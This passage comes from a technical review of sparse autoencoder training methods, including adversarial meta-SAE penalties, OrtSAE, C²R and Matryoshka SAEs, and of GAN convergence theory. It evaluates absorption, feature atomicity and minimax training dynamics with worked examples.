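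The other explanation is that the joint latents have become narrower without becoming more atomic. Narrow latents are often easier to describe, and Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents score higher. Splitting and absorption also tend to be more common in those SAEs. Levinson replies that a solo latent often fires together with several distinct joint latents, as it should if the penalty separates blended latents. But the same pattern appears when a larger SAE splits a latent into narrower ones, so it is consistent with both explanations.

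### The runs on Gemma 2 9B

Levinson repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B but stopped before the SAEs had finished training, and describes the results as "directional". The best setting was again $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, with a fuzzing score 8.6% above the solo SAE's. Finding the same best setting on a second model is mild evidence that the choice was not luck alone. The 8.6% is the best of several results, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

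The larger concern is the Gemma model itself, for which Levinson reports a baseline loss of 7.12 nats, compared with 3.47 for GPT-2 large. A loss of 7.12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1,240 possible next tokens, compared with 32 for GPT-2. Gemma 2 9B is much larger and newer, so its loss on ordinary text should be lower than GPT-2's.

One possible cause is a missing beginning-of-sequence token, which should start every text given to Gemma. Many language models direct spare attention to the first position, and removing the token that is usually there can disrupt their predictions. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) reported that training the first generation of Gemma requires this token and that omitting it raised the loss. That is weak evidence about Gemma 2, and the figure could also come from an error in the loss calculation or in how Levinson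 loaded the model.

If the loss is correct, the SAEs were trained on a model that was not working normally. Their latents could still be meaningful, and some clearly respond to recognisable words. But the results would be weak evidence about whether joint training works on a normally working Gemma 2 9B, and a cross-entropy overhead measured from that baseline would be hard to compare with GPT-2's.

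### "Too", "let" and "cookies"

Levinson's most intuitive evidence comes from words with several meanings. Levinson looked for solo latents that often fired on the same tokens as two or more joint latents, then compared the descriptions of the solo and joint latents. The first two words below come from GPT-2 large and the other two from Gemma 2 9B.

| Solo latent and score | Joint latent | $\varphi$ with the solo latent | Score |
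|---|---|---|---|
| "too", 0.727 | Excess ("too hot") | 0.710 | 0.681 |
| | Addition ("me too") | 0.799 | 0.174 |
| "let", 0.641 | Suggestion ("let's go") | 0.692 | 0.646 |
| | Change of topic ("let me now turn to") | 0.486 | 0.273 |
| | Permission | 0.435 | 0.497 |
| "cookies", 0.493 | Food | 0.741 | 0.548 |
| | Web privacy and browser storage | 0.875 | 0.345 |
| | Web technology and user tracking | 0.621 | 0.541 |
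| "flash", 0.602 | Sudden event | 0.857 | 0.363 |
| | Adobe Flash software | 0.173 | 0.725 |

The joint latents do not score better overall than the solo latents, although their descriptions appear to separate the meanings cleanly. Only four of the ten joint latents score higher than the solo latent they came from, and the joint latents' average is lower for every word. The Adobe Flash latent is the clearest success, with a specific meaning and the highest score of any latent in the Gemma analysis.

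The values of $\varphi$ also show that two of the splits are less clean than they look. For rare latents that overlap this much, $\varphi$ is close to

$$\varphi \approx \frac{N_{11}}{\sqrt{N_i N_j}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varphi^2 \approx \frac{N_{11}}{N_i} \cdot \frac{N_{11}}{N_j}$$

where $N_i$ and $N_j$ count the tokens on which each latent fires and $N_{11}$ counts those on which both do. Neither fraction can exceed 1, so the joint latent must fire on at least a share $\varphi^2$ of the solo latent's tokens. For "cookies", that is at least 55% for the food latent and at least 77% for the web privacy latent. These add up to more than 100%, which means that both latents fire on at least 31% of the solo latent's tokens. They cannot represent fully separate meanings. The same calculation gives an overlap of at least 14% for the two "too" latents. For "let" and "flash", the numbers allow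 a complete separation but do not prove one.

The description of the solo latent for "too" mentions only the sense of excess, but the joint latent for "me too" fires on at least 64% of the solo latent's tokens. If the "me too" label is right, the solo description misses much of what the solo latent responds to, even though that description has the highest fuzzing score in the table. The "me too" label scores 0.174, so it may be wrong, in which case the split into two senses is doubtful.

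The first possibility would fit a weakness that Paulo and colleagues describe. A description that identifies the right token but not the right context can still score well on fuzzing. When the test replaces "cookies" with a random word, a description that mentions cookies is enough to identify the real example, whatever kind of cookie the latent responds to. Fuzzing is therefore a poor test of whether a latent mixes two senses of a word. Detection tests this better, and Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason. EleutherAI also suggested drawing false examples from latents with similar decoder directions. A description of the food latent would then have to exclude browser cookies.

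The penalty was designed to make latents more atomic by removing components that other latents can supply, so even a perfect separation of senses would be a different result. The Einstein latent that Bart and colleagues decomposed combines science, fame and German names, all of which apply to Einstein at once. The "blue square" latent of Leask and colleagues likewise requires both blue and square. The "cookies" latent responds to food *or* web technology, which rarely apply to the same token, so splitting it means giving each meaning its own latent.

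Splitting can even make latents easier to decompose. Suppose the word "cookie" has a direction $W$, food has a direction $F$ and web technology has a direction $B$, all perpendicular and of length 1. A solo latent might write only $W$, and general latents for food and technology would supply the meaning. Two sense latents might instead write $(W+F)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(W+B)/\sqrt{2}$. A meta-SAE with directions for $W$, $F$ and $B$ could reconstruct both of these compounds exactly. "Talk" split into seven latents this way in the larger SAEs of Bart and colleagues, who treated the split as a sign that those latents were not atomic. Levinson's case studies don't show whether the sense latents have this form, because they cover only the latents' descriptions and firing patterns, not their decoder directions.

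The case studies also lack a control for the random seed. About a quarter of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment had no close match in a typical second run, so two solo SAEs will often divide the same word differently. Running Levinson's search on two solo SAEs would measure how many such splits occur without a penalty. Searching for joint latents that each match several solo latents would test whether joint training also merges meanings. Without these comparisons, four examples cannot show that the penalty makes splitting more common.

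### The tests that would settle more

The most direct test is to train a new meta-SAE on each finished dictionary, with all decoder directions first scaled to length 1 to rule out the rescaling loophole. If joint training works as intended, the new meta-SAE should explain less of the joint SAE's directions than of the solo SAE's. This test would take little compute and would show whether the joint SAE had merely learned to exploit weaknesses in its own adversary, but Levinson does not report it.

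Levinson reports no absorption score either, so the fall in $|\varphi|$ remains ambiguous. It would look like progress if the "starts with S" latent fired on more of the words it should, and like absorption if it fired on fewer.

Levinson also compares the joint SAE only with solo SAEs, not with rival methods such as OrtSAE, which the paper cites. OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions without an adversary, so the experiments cannot show whether the second network is worth its added complexity. Levinson acknowledges other limits, including the use of a single layer in each model.

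Levinson has released the code, so all of these tests are feasible, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication as of December 2026. On the existing evidence, the loss of reconstruction quality on GPT-2 large is clearer than the gain in atomicity. The fuzzing gain is more promising than the atomicity gain because Levinson did not select the GPT-2 setting for it. However, it is less than one percentage point in accuracy and needs to be repeated with several seeds.

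## Penalties and architectures that need no adversary

Levinson's experiments don't show whether an SAE needs an adversary to learn more atomic latents. Several simpler methods with the same goal either add a fixed penalty on similar decoder directions or change the SAE's structure or training data. Evaluations of these methods measured absorption directly, and some also trained a fresh meta-SAE on the finished dictionary. Levinson's results include neither test.

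### Keeping directions apart

The idea of a dictionary whose directions overlap as little as possible comes from signal processing. *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) restates a 2005 theorem that if no two directions are too similar, each activation has only one sufficiently sparse decomposition. The theorem uses the same condition that Hu and colleagues use for their atoms.

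SAEs are too large for this guarantee to apply. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and Welch's 1974 bound implies that any 65,536 directions in that space include a pair with a similarity of at least 0.02. Even if no pair exceeded this minimum, the theorem would cover at most 24 active latents. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that published SAEs often exceed even a much looser bound, which is 0.31 for a dictionary of this size.

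Till brought the idea to SAEs in 2024, at the end of *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, by proposing to add the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of decoder directions to the loss. Till suggested that if the model's true features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should barely affect reconstruction and should uncover features that the ordinary SAE missed. If they are not, reconstruction should get much worse.

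A commenter soon tried a variant on a one-layer model, with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, at an L0 of 17 to 18. The small loss in reconstruction was encouraging, but the test did not show that the latents were any more atomic.

### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, turned the idea into a method that works for large dictionaries, and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their penalty considers only each latent's most similar neighbour:

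$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{j \in C(i),\; j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\right)^2$$

Here $C(i)$ is a random group of latents, or chunk, that contains latent $i$. Comparing all pairs of 65,536 latents would take about two billion comparisons per training step. OrtSAE instead shuffles the latents into eight chunks of 8,192 at each step and compares them only within each chunk. The penalty misses two very similar latents when they land in different chunks, but they share a chunk in about an eighth of the steps, or roughly 30,000 times over 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048.

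The main experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The penalty had a weight of 0.25. At an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report four changes relative to an ordinary BatchTopK SAE:

- The absorption rate fell by 0.17, or 65%, which implies a drop from about 0.26 to 0.09. A comparison of chunk sizes in the same paper gives OrtSAE rates of about 0.15 to 0.20, so the true reduction may be smaller.
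- Composition fell by 0.06, or 15%. The measure is the share of the decoder directions' variance that a newly trained meta-SAE explains.
- The paper's "9% more distinct features" means that 9% of OrtSAE latents had no counterpart in a BatchTopK SAE with a cosine similarity of 0.2 or more. For BatchTopK latents, the figure was 1.5%.
- Explained variance was slightly lower, with OrtSAE at about 0.77 to 0.78.

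OrtSAE added 0.0786 nats to the language model's loss, only 1% more than the 0.0779 nats the BatchTopK SAE added. Levinson's adversarial penalty increased the added loss by about a quarter. The two experiments used different models and dictionaries, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, again at an L0 of 70. The table also includes the Matryoshka SAE, a nested design explained later in this section.

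| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Average highest cosine similarity | Variance a meta-SAE explains | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |
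| Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |

The lower similarity is unsurprising, since OrtSAE trains for it. The meta-SAE result is more informative because OrtSAE trains without a meta-SAE. Its penalty on pairs of features made the dictionary harder to decompose jointly, which is the goal of the adversarial method.

The improvement may be larger than it looks. The meta-SAE had 16,384 meta-latents for 65,536 decoder directions, so it could explain about 25% of the variance by copying a quarter of the directions, even if the directions had nothing in common. Measured from that baseline, the explained variance on Gemma falls from 0.24 to 0.09. An adversary of the same size and sparsity would have little left to remove.

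The "distinct features" result is less convincing because dead latents may account for some of it. When Jin and colleagues trained their own OrtSAE on Gemma 2 2B, 4.6% of its latents were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. The penalty still acts on a dead latent's decoder direction and can push it into an empty part of the space, where it resembles no latent in the other SAE. If Korznikov and colleagues' SAE had the same share of dead latents and their count included them, dead latents could make up half of the 9%.

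Korznikov and colleagues also decomposed individual BatchTopK latents into OrtSAE latents. A latent for the word "Queen" split into one for "Queen" and one for royal titles, and a latent for "jaw" split into "jaw", the mouth, and the token "aw". These reconstructions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original latents, far closer than the meta-latents came to the Einstein latent. But they selected examples that met this threshold, so the examples do not show how many latents decompose this well.

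### What a pairwise penalty can miss

A latent can be an exact sum of other latents without being very similar to any of them. Take two directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1, at an angle of 120 degrees, and let $c = a + b$. The sum also has length 1, and lies halfway between them:

$$a \cdot b = -0.5, \qquad c \cdot a = c \cdot b = 0.5$$

Latents $a$ and $b$ together reconstruct $c$ perfectly, although neither is very close to it. The threshold of 0.7 that many studies use to find matching latents would class $c$ as new. OrtSAE's penalty on $c$ is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, a quarter of its maximum, while a meta-SAE that contains $a$ and $b$ gives $c$ the maximum penalty of 1.

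The gap widens with the number of parts. If $n$ perpendicular directions contribute equally, the compound has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each. If the parts point slightly away from each other, as $a$ and $b$ do, the similarity can be as low as $1/n$.

| Number of parts | Similarity with each part, perpendicular parts | Lowest possible similarity with each part | OrtSAE penalty at the lowest similarity |
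|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

On Gemma, the similarity between an OrtSAE latent and the other latent most similar to it averages 0.11. Even at that level, a latent could be the exact sum of nine others.

A pairwise penalty is even weaker when the dictionary lacks the individual features that its latents combine. Suppose each latent combines four features in equal proportions from a pool of 1,000 perpendicular ones, and no two latents share more than one feature. Then no two latents have a similarity above 0.25, which is lower than the BatchTopK average in the table. The pool allows 83,250 such latents, so a dictionary of 65,536 could consist entirely of them. A meta-SAE with 1,000 meta-latents, four active at a time, could reconstruct every one of them perfectly.

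An adversary could catch this kind of structure and OrtSAE could not, but it does not seem to be common. The meta-SAE explained only 34% of the variance of OrtSAE's decoder directions on Gemma, so at most about a third of the latents could be four-part compounds like these, assuming the meta-SAE's training would have found them. Compounds with more parts are harder to rule out because that meta-SAE could use only about four meta-latents per direction, compared with about eight for Levinson's.

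An adversary has the opposite weakness. A meta-latent halfway between two latents with a similarity of 0.7 explains a total squared length of 1.7, while a meta-latent for 85 latents with pairwise similarities of only 0.1 explains 9.4. A small meta-SAE therefore learns what many latents share and misses the isolated near-duplicates that OrtSAE's penalty targets. Combining the two penalties would be a natural next thing to test.

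Penalising all pairs does not solve the problem either. Miller and colleagues add up the squared similarities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

For a compound of $n$ equal, perpendicular parts, the squared similarities with those parts add up to 1 for any $n$, so this sum can detect compounds with many parts. But in a dictionary of 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, each latent's squared similarities with all the others must add up to at least 27 on average, so the extra 1 from a compound's parts hardly stands out. The sum is also the same whether the overlap comes from eight latents or is spread over thousands. Only a method that searches for sparse reconstructions can distinguish these cases.

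Miller and colleagues provide useful evidence on steering. Adding $\alpha$ to latent $l$ changes the reading along another direction $d_j$ by $\alpha\,(d_j \cdot d_l)$, so perpendicular directions should allow cleaner interventions. The team fine-tuned an existing SAE with 65,536 latents on mathematics problems, with 20 latents active per token, and computed the penalty on 1,024 random latents at each step. They then inserted the SAE into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the language model around it.

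The test used 30 word problems about men and 12 latents for male first names. In each problem, the researchers switched off the latent for the name in the text and switched on another name's latent. Across 3,960 combinations, the model used the new name 60.1% of the time without the penalty and 70.9% with the strongest of three penalties. Its accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

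The gain is substantial, but the language model had adapted to the SAE, so the experiment does not show that the penalty reveals features of an unmodified model. The penalty also left more latents dead. At ten times the strongest weight in the main tests, the SAE used fewer than half as many latents as it did without a penalty. In a preliminary version trained on Wikipedia text, the model mostly produced false statements.

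### C²R

Jin and colleagues argue that similar directions matter mainly when they belong to latents that carry a lot of activity. Their method, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, multiplies the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2 \left(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_{j(i)}\|\right)$$

Here $j(i)$ is the latent most similar to latent $i$, and $\rho_i$ is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to 0. The vector $Z_i$ contains the activations of latent $i$ on every token in the batch, and $\|Z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

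The lengths make the method different from an L1 penalty. Suppose a feature occurs with strength 1 on 100 tokens. One latent that covers all of them has a length of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Two latents with the same direction that cover 50 tokens each have a combined length of $2\sqrt{50} = 14.1$. The activations sum to 100 in both cases, so L1 penalises them equally, while C²R penalises the single latent less. Jin and colleagues describe the method as a penalty on co-activation, but this example shows that it also penalises splitting a feature between latents that never fire on the same token.

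In the earlier example with "starts with S" and "short", absorption also lowers L1 but raises the sum of the two lengths, divided by the square root of the batch size, from 0.724 to 0.763.

Partial absorption is more complicated. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the parent's contribution that the child latent takes over, $A$ the sum of the parent's squared activations on inputs without the child, and $B$ the sum of the child's squared activations. More absorption increases the combined length only when

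$$\alpha \geq \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}$$

In the example, $A/B$ is 4 and the threshold is one third. Below that threshold, the lengths alone would reward a little more absorption. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked in their SAEs met the condition. The median ratio $A/B$ was about 82, which gives a threshold of 0.10.

The condition leaves out the factor $\rho_i^2$. When the parent and child directions are perpendicular, this factor discourages absorption because it is 0 without absorption and grows as the child latent takes over more of the parent. In the example, the complete penalty is therefore lowest at zero absorption, even though the part that depends only on the lengths is lowest at one third.

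Ablations on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 100 active latents, confirm that the method depends on penalising only similar neighbours. Jin and colleagues used a score based on KL divergence, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well each SAE preserves the model's predictions. The full method scored 0.963, but removing the factor $\rho_i^2$ lowered the score to 0.844. Applying the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours reduced absorption to 0.026, less than half the full method's rate. But the latents' average highest cosine similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.57, which shows that a dictionary can have low absorption and still be very redundant.

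The comparison with other methods used five training runs each, again at an L0 of 100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Average highest cosine similarity | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |

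C²R and OrtSAE had similar results, and their intervals for absorption overlap. C²R also had less absorption than OrtSAE in single runs on Llama 3 8B (0.041 against 0.098), Qwen3 8B, another layer of Gemma and two other sets of training data. Because C²R did better in all of these runs, its advantage is likely real, though probably modest on Gemma. C²R also had fewer dead latents (0.9%).

Matryoshka had the lowest absorption on every model except Qwen3 8B, where even the ordinary SAE's rate was below 0.01. According to the paper's text, C²R had the lowest absorption on both larger models, but in the paper's own results for Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka's rate was lower, at 0.035.

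### Features that really do overlap

All these penalties treat similar directions as a fault of the SAE. Till warned that a strong penalty could hide true features if some of them point in similar directions, and later work suggests that many do. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds on evidence that in language models, the directions for parent and child concepts are perpendicular, but those for concepts on the same level can overlap. "Mammal" and "dog" would then be perpendicular, while "labrador" and "poodle" might not be. A penalty that treats every pair alike cannot preserve this structure, which the paper calls conditional orthogonality.

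A penalty on positive similarities could go wrong for the days of the week. It would favour the three directions from the earlier example over the seven day latents, because directions 120 degrees apart have no positive similarities. Most days would then need two latents, and no latent would stand for a particular day.

Rare features are at greater risk of distortion under OrtSAE than under C²R. A latent that fires a tenth as often contributes about a tenth as much to the reconstruction loss, but OrtSAE's penalty on its direction stays the same, so the penalty can more easily push rare latents away from the model's features. C²R scales the penalty with activity, which Jin and colleagues present as protection for rare and newly formed latents. They acknowledge that their method may still suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

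OrtSAE loses little explained variance, which suggests that such damage is limited overall. But damage to rare features could go undetected, because they have little effect on the average.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Six months after suggesting adversarial training, Bussmann published a different solution. In a Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, small dictionaries sit inside larger ones and each has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train all of them together with the loss

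$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \left\| x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i \right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents appear in all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 only in the largest.

This changes the incentive for absorption. In the example with "starts with S" and "short", suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent and the outer one contains both latents. The outer reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption. Without absorption, the inner dictionary misses the child's direction on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. With absorption, the parent latent doesn't fire on those inputs, so the inner dictionary misses both directions and the error doubles to 0.10.

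The protection applies only when the parent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the child. If both are among the last 34,816 latents, which make up more than half the SAE, the nested loss does nothing to keep them separate.

The gains on Gemma 2 2B were nevertheless large. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter, and BatchTopK needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the SAE had a separate latent for that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept both a general latent that covered the name and a latent specific to it.

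Explained variance at an L0 of 40 dropped from 72% to 70%. Bussmann and colleagues expected some drop, since the nested reconstructions keep the SAE from using absorption to save latents. The effect on the language model's predictions depends on sparsity. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the Matryoshka SAE added 15% more to the language model's loss than BatchTopK did at an L0 of 40, but about 1% more at 70. OrtSAE added 2% more at 40 and 1% more at 70.

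Bussmann and colleagues report about 50% extra training time for five nested dictionaries, while Korznikov and colleagues measured 15%. A version of OrtSAE that computes its penalty every fifth step took 4% to 11% longer to train than BatchTopK, depending on the number of chunks.

Nesting also introduces an error called feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described in 2025. When a dictionary is too narrow to give correlated features their own latents, it merges those features. Korznikov and colleagues call this a weakness of Matryoshka SAEs, whose inner dictionaries are narrow by design.

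Hedging already appears in the two-latent example. The inner dictionary has one latent for inputs that contain either $P$ alone or $P$ and $C$ together. With only the inner reconstruction loss, the best direction for that latent would be $0.97P + 0.23C$, because including some of the child reduces the error on "short". The outer reconstruction loss pulls the latent back towards $P$, but with equal weights the best direction is still about $0.99P + 0.12C$. So the parent latent fires on all the right inputs, but adds a little of "short" to the reconstruction each time. In absorption, by contrast, the specific latent takes in the general feature.

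This contamination is small here but grows as the child becomes more common relative to the parent. An adversarial or orthogonality penalty might help remove it, because the tilted parent latent overlaps with the child latent.

### Masked tokens, trees and matching pursuit

*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) changes the training text but not the loss. It replaces each token with "..." with 30% probability before the text enters the language model, then trains the SAE on the resulting activations. This is meant to break up words that usually occur together, so that the SAE is less likely to merge their features.

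They added masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. The scores below are for absorption, on a scale where higher is better.

| Model | Training | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Without masking | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia 160M | With masking | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Without masking | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
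| Gemma 2 2B | With masking | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most in the sparsest SAEs, where absorption is worst, and slightly worsened Gemma's scores at an L0 of 80 and 160. At an L0 of 20, explained variance dropped by less than one percentage point on both models. Raising the masking probability from 30% to 50% on Pythia improved the absorption score further, to 89.6, but reduced explained variance from 71.3% to 69.5%.

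It is unclear why masking reduces absorption of first letters. Absorption fails when the child feature can occur without its parent, but replacing "short" with "..." removes the word and its first letter together. Masking can separate a word from its context, so it should work better against compounds such as "the" in mathematical prose. The measured gains of two to four points may come from an indirect effect, and replications with several seeds would help show whether they are reliable.

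Other designs build the hierarchy into the SAE. In *Tree SAE*, each child latent has an assigned parent and can fire only when the parent does. The parent could still fire very weakly. To discourage this, the loss requires each layer of the tree, together with the layers above it, to reconstruct the activation. During training, the method also moves dead children to parents that need them.

*Tree SAE* shows that firing patterns alone do not establish a hierarchy. A latent for times of day seemed to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired weakly whenever the political latent did. Another latent fired on 20% of all tokens, had no clear meaning and looked like the parent of almost every other latent. The method therefore also requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to point towards the child concept, whose direction it estimates with a linear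 probe.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces the usual one-step encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time. At each step, the encoder picks the decoder direction $d$ that best matches the remaining error $r$ and subtracts its contribution:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (d \cdot r)\,d$$

After matching pursuit picks a direction, the remaining error is perpendicular to it, so the latents selected for one input tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Latents that never fire together, such as those for different days, can still overlap. Matching pursuit therefore suits conditional orthogonality better than a penalty on every pair does, but it doesn't remove the reward for compounds. Given an input $P + C$ and a dictionary with $P$, $C$ and $(P+C)/\sqrt{2}$, it picks the compound first because the compound matches the input best, and no error remains.

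## What earlier adversarial training shows about convergence

OrtSAE, C²R and Matryoshka SAEs each minimise one loss. Levinson's method trains two networks whose losses conflict, so an update that improves one can undo the other's progress. Researchers have studied this kind of training mostly in GANs. Fewer have used an adversary to make the units of a code statistically independent, which is closer to the aim of atomic latents.

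### The minimax game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, and the discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that a sample is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

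The discriminator's updates raise $V$ and the generator's updates lower it. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probability densities of real and generated samples. If an image is three times as likely in the real data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator gives it 0.75. When the generator matches the data exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and $V$ is $-\log 4$, or about −1.39. No generator can get a lower value against its best discriminator.

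At an equilibrium, neither network can lower its own loss by changing its parameters while the other's stay fixed. Convergence raises three separate questions: whether an equilibrium exists, whether gradient steps reach it, and whether it is the solution the researcher wanted.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the answer to all three questions is yes under strong assumptions. They assumed that both networks have unlimited capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and that each update changes the density $p_g$ directly. With the discriminator at its optimum, the game's value is convex in $p_g$, so the game reduces to ordinary minimisation with a single solution. Real training changes a network's weights, and the value is not convex in those. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs points out that the convergence result does not apply to deep networks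 for this reason.

An equilibrium may not even exist when the networks are limited in size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, covers arguments that a mixture of several generators can fool every discriminator in a limited class. It treats training dynamics as a separate problem, since gradient steps may never find a good equilibrium even if one exists.

### A game that plain gradient steps never solve

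The simplest example has two players with one number each:

$$\min_x \max_y \; xy$$

The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because whenever one number is nonzero, the other player can gain by moving. If both players take gradient steps at the same time with learning rate $\eta$, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t$$

Starting from (1, 0) with $\eta = 0.5$, the players move to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 1), (0.25, 1.375) and (−0.44, 1.5). They circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. Squaring and adding the two updates shows why:

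$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The distance from the equilibrium grows at every step, whatever the learning rate. A smaller rate only slows the spiral. At $\eta = 0.1$, a full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%.

If the players alternate instead, with $y$ responding to the new value of $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays constant. The players therefore stay on a closed orbit and neither diverge nor converge.

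The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, does converge on this game. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and applies that gradient from the original position. The update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta^2)\,x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = (1 - \eta^2)\,y_t + \eta\, x_t$$

and the squared distance shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. Optimistic gradient descent is a cheaper approximation. It replaces the trial step with the previous gradient, moving along twice the current gradient minus the last one.

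Another remedy is to damp one player by subtracting $y^2/2$ from the objective, which pulls $y$ towards 0 without moving the equilibrium. The table shows each method's distance from the equilibrium, starting from (1, 0) with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Update rule | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating | between 0.97 and 1.03 | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
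| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Simultaneous, with $y$ damped | 0.008 | below $10^{-20}$ |

Extragradient steps are guaranteed to converge when the learning rate is small enough and the game is smooth and convex-concave (convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising player). *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) lists these games among the few well-understood cases. Neural networks almost never satisfy the convex-concave condition, so extragradient and optimistic steps are heuristics when used to train them, though they do remove one known cause of cycling.

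### The Dirac-GAN

GANs can cycle in the same way. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) constructed a GAN with only two parameters, the Dirac-GAN. All real data sit at the point 0, and the generator puts all its samples at the point $\theta$. The discriminator gives a sample at $x$ the score $\psi x$. The loss is

$$L(\theta, \psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$$

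The generator lowers $L$ and the discriminator raises it. When $\theta$ is positive, the discriminator's slope $\psi$ grows and pushes $\theta$ back towards the data at 0. But the slope is steepest just as $\theta$ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots, and the same thing happens in reverse when $\theta$ is negative.

Near the equilibrium, $f(\psi\theta)$ is approximately $f(0) + \psi\theta/2$, which is the game $xy$ scaled by one half, plus a constant. Mescheder and colleagues analyse it through the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the gradients change near the equilibrium. Deviations shrink along directions where the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grow where it is positive, while an imaginary part produces rotation. Here the eigenvalues are $\pm f'(0)i = \pm 0.5i$, so the parameters only rotate around the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2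 + \psi^2$ stays constant, but with simultaneous steps of any finite size, the parameters spiral outwards.

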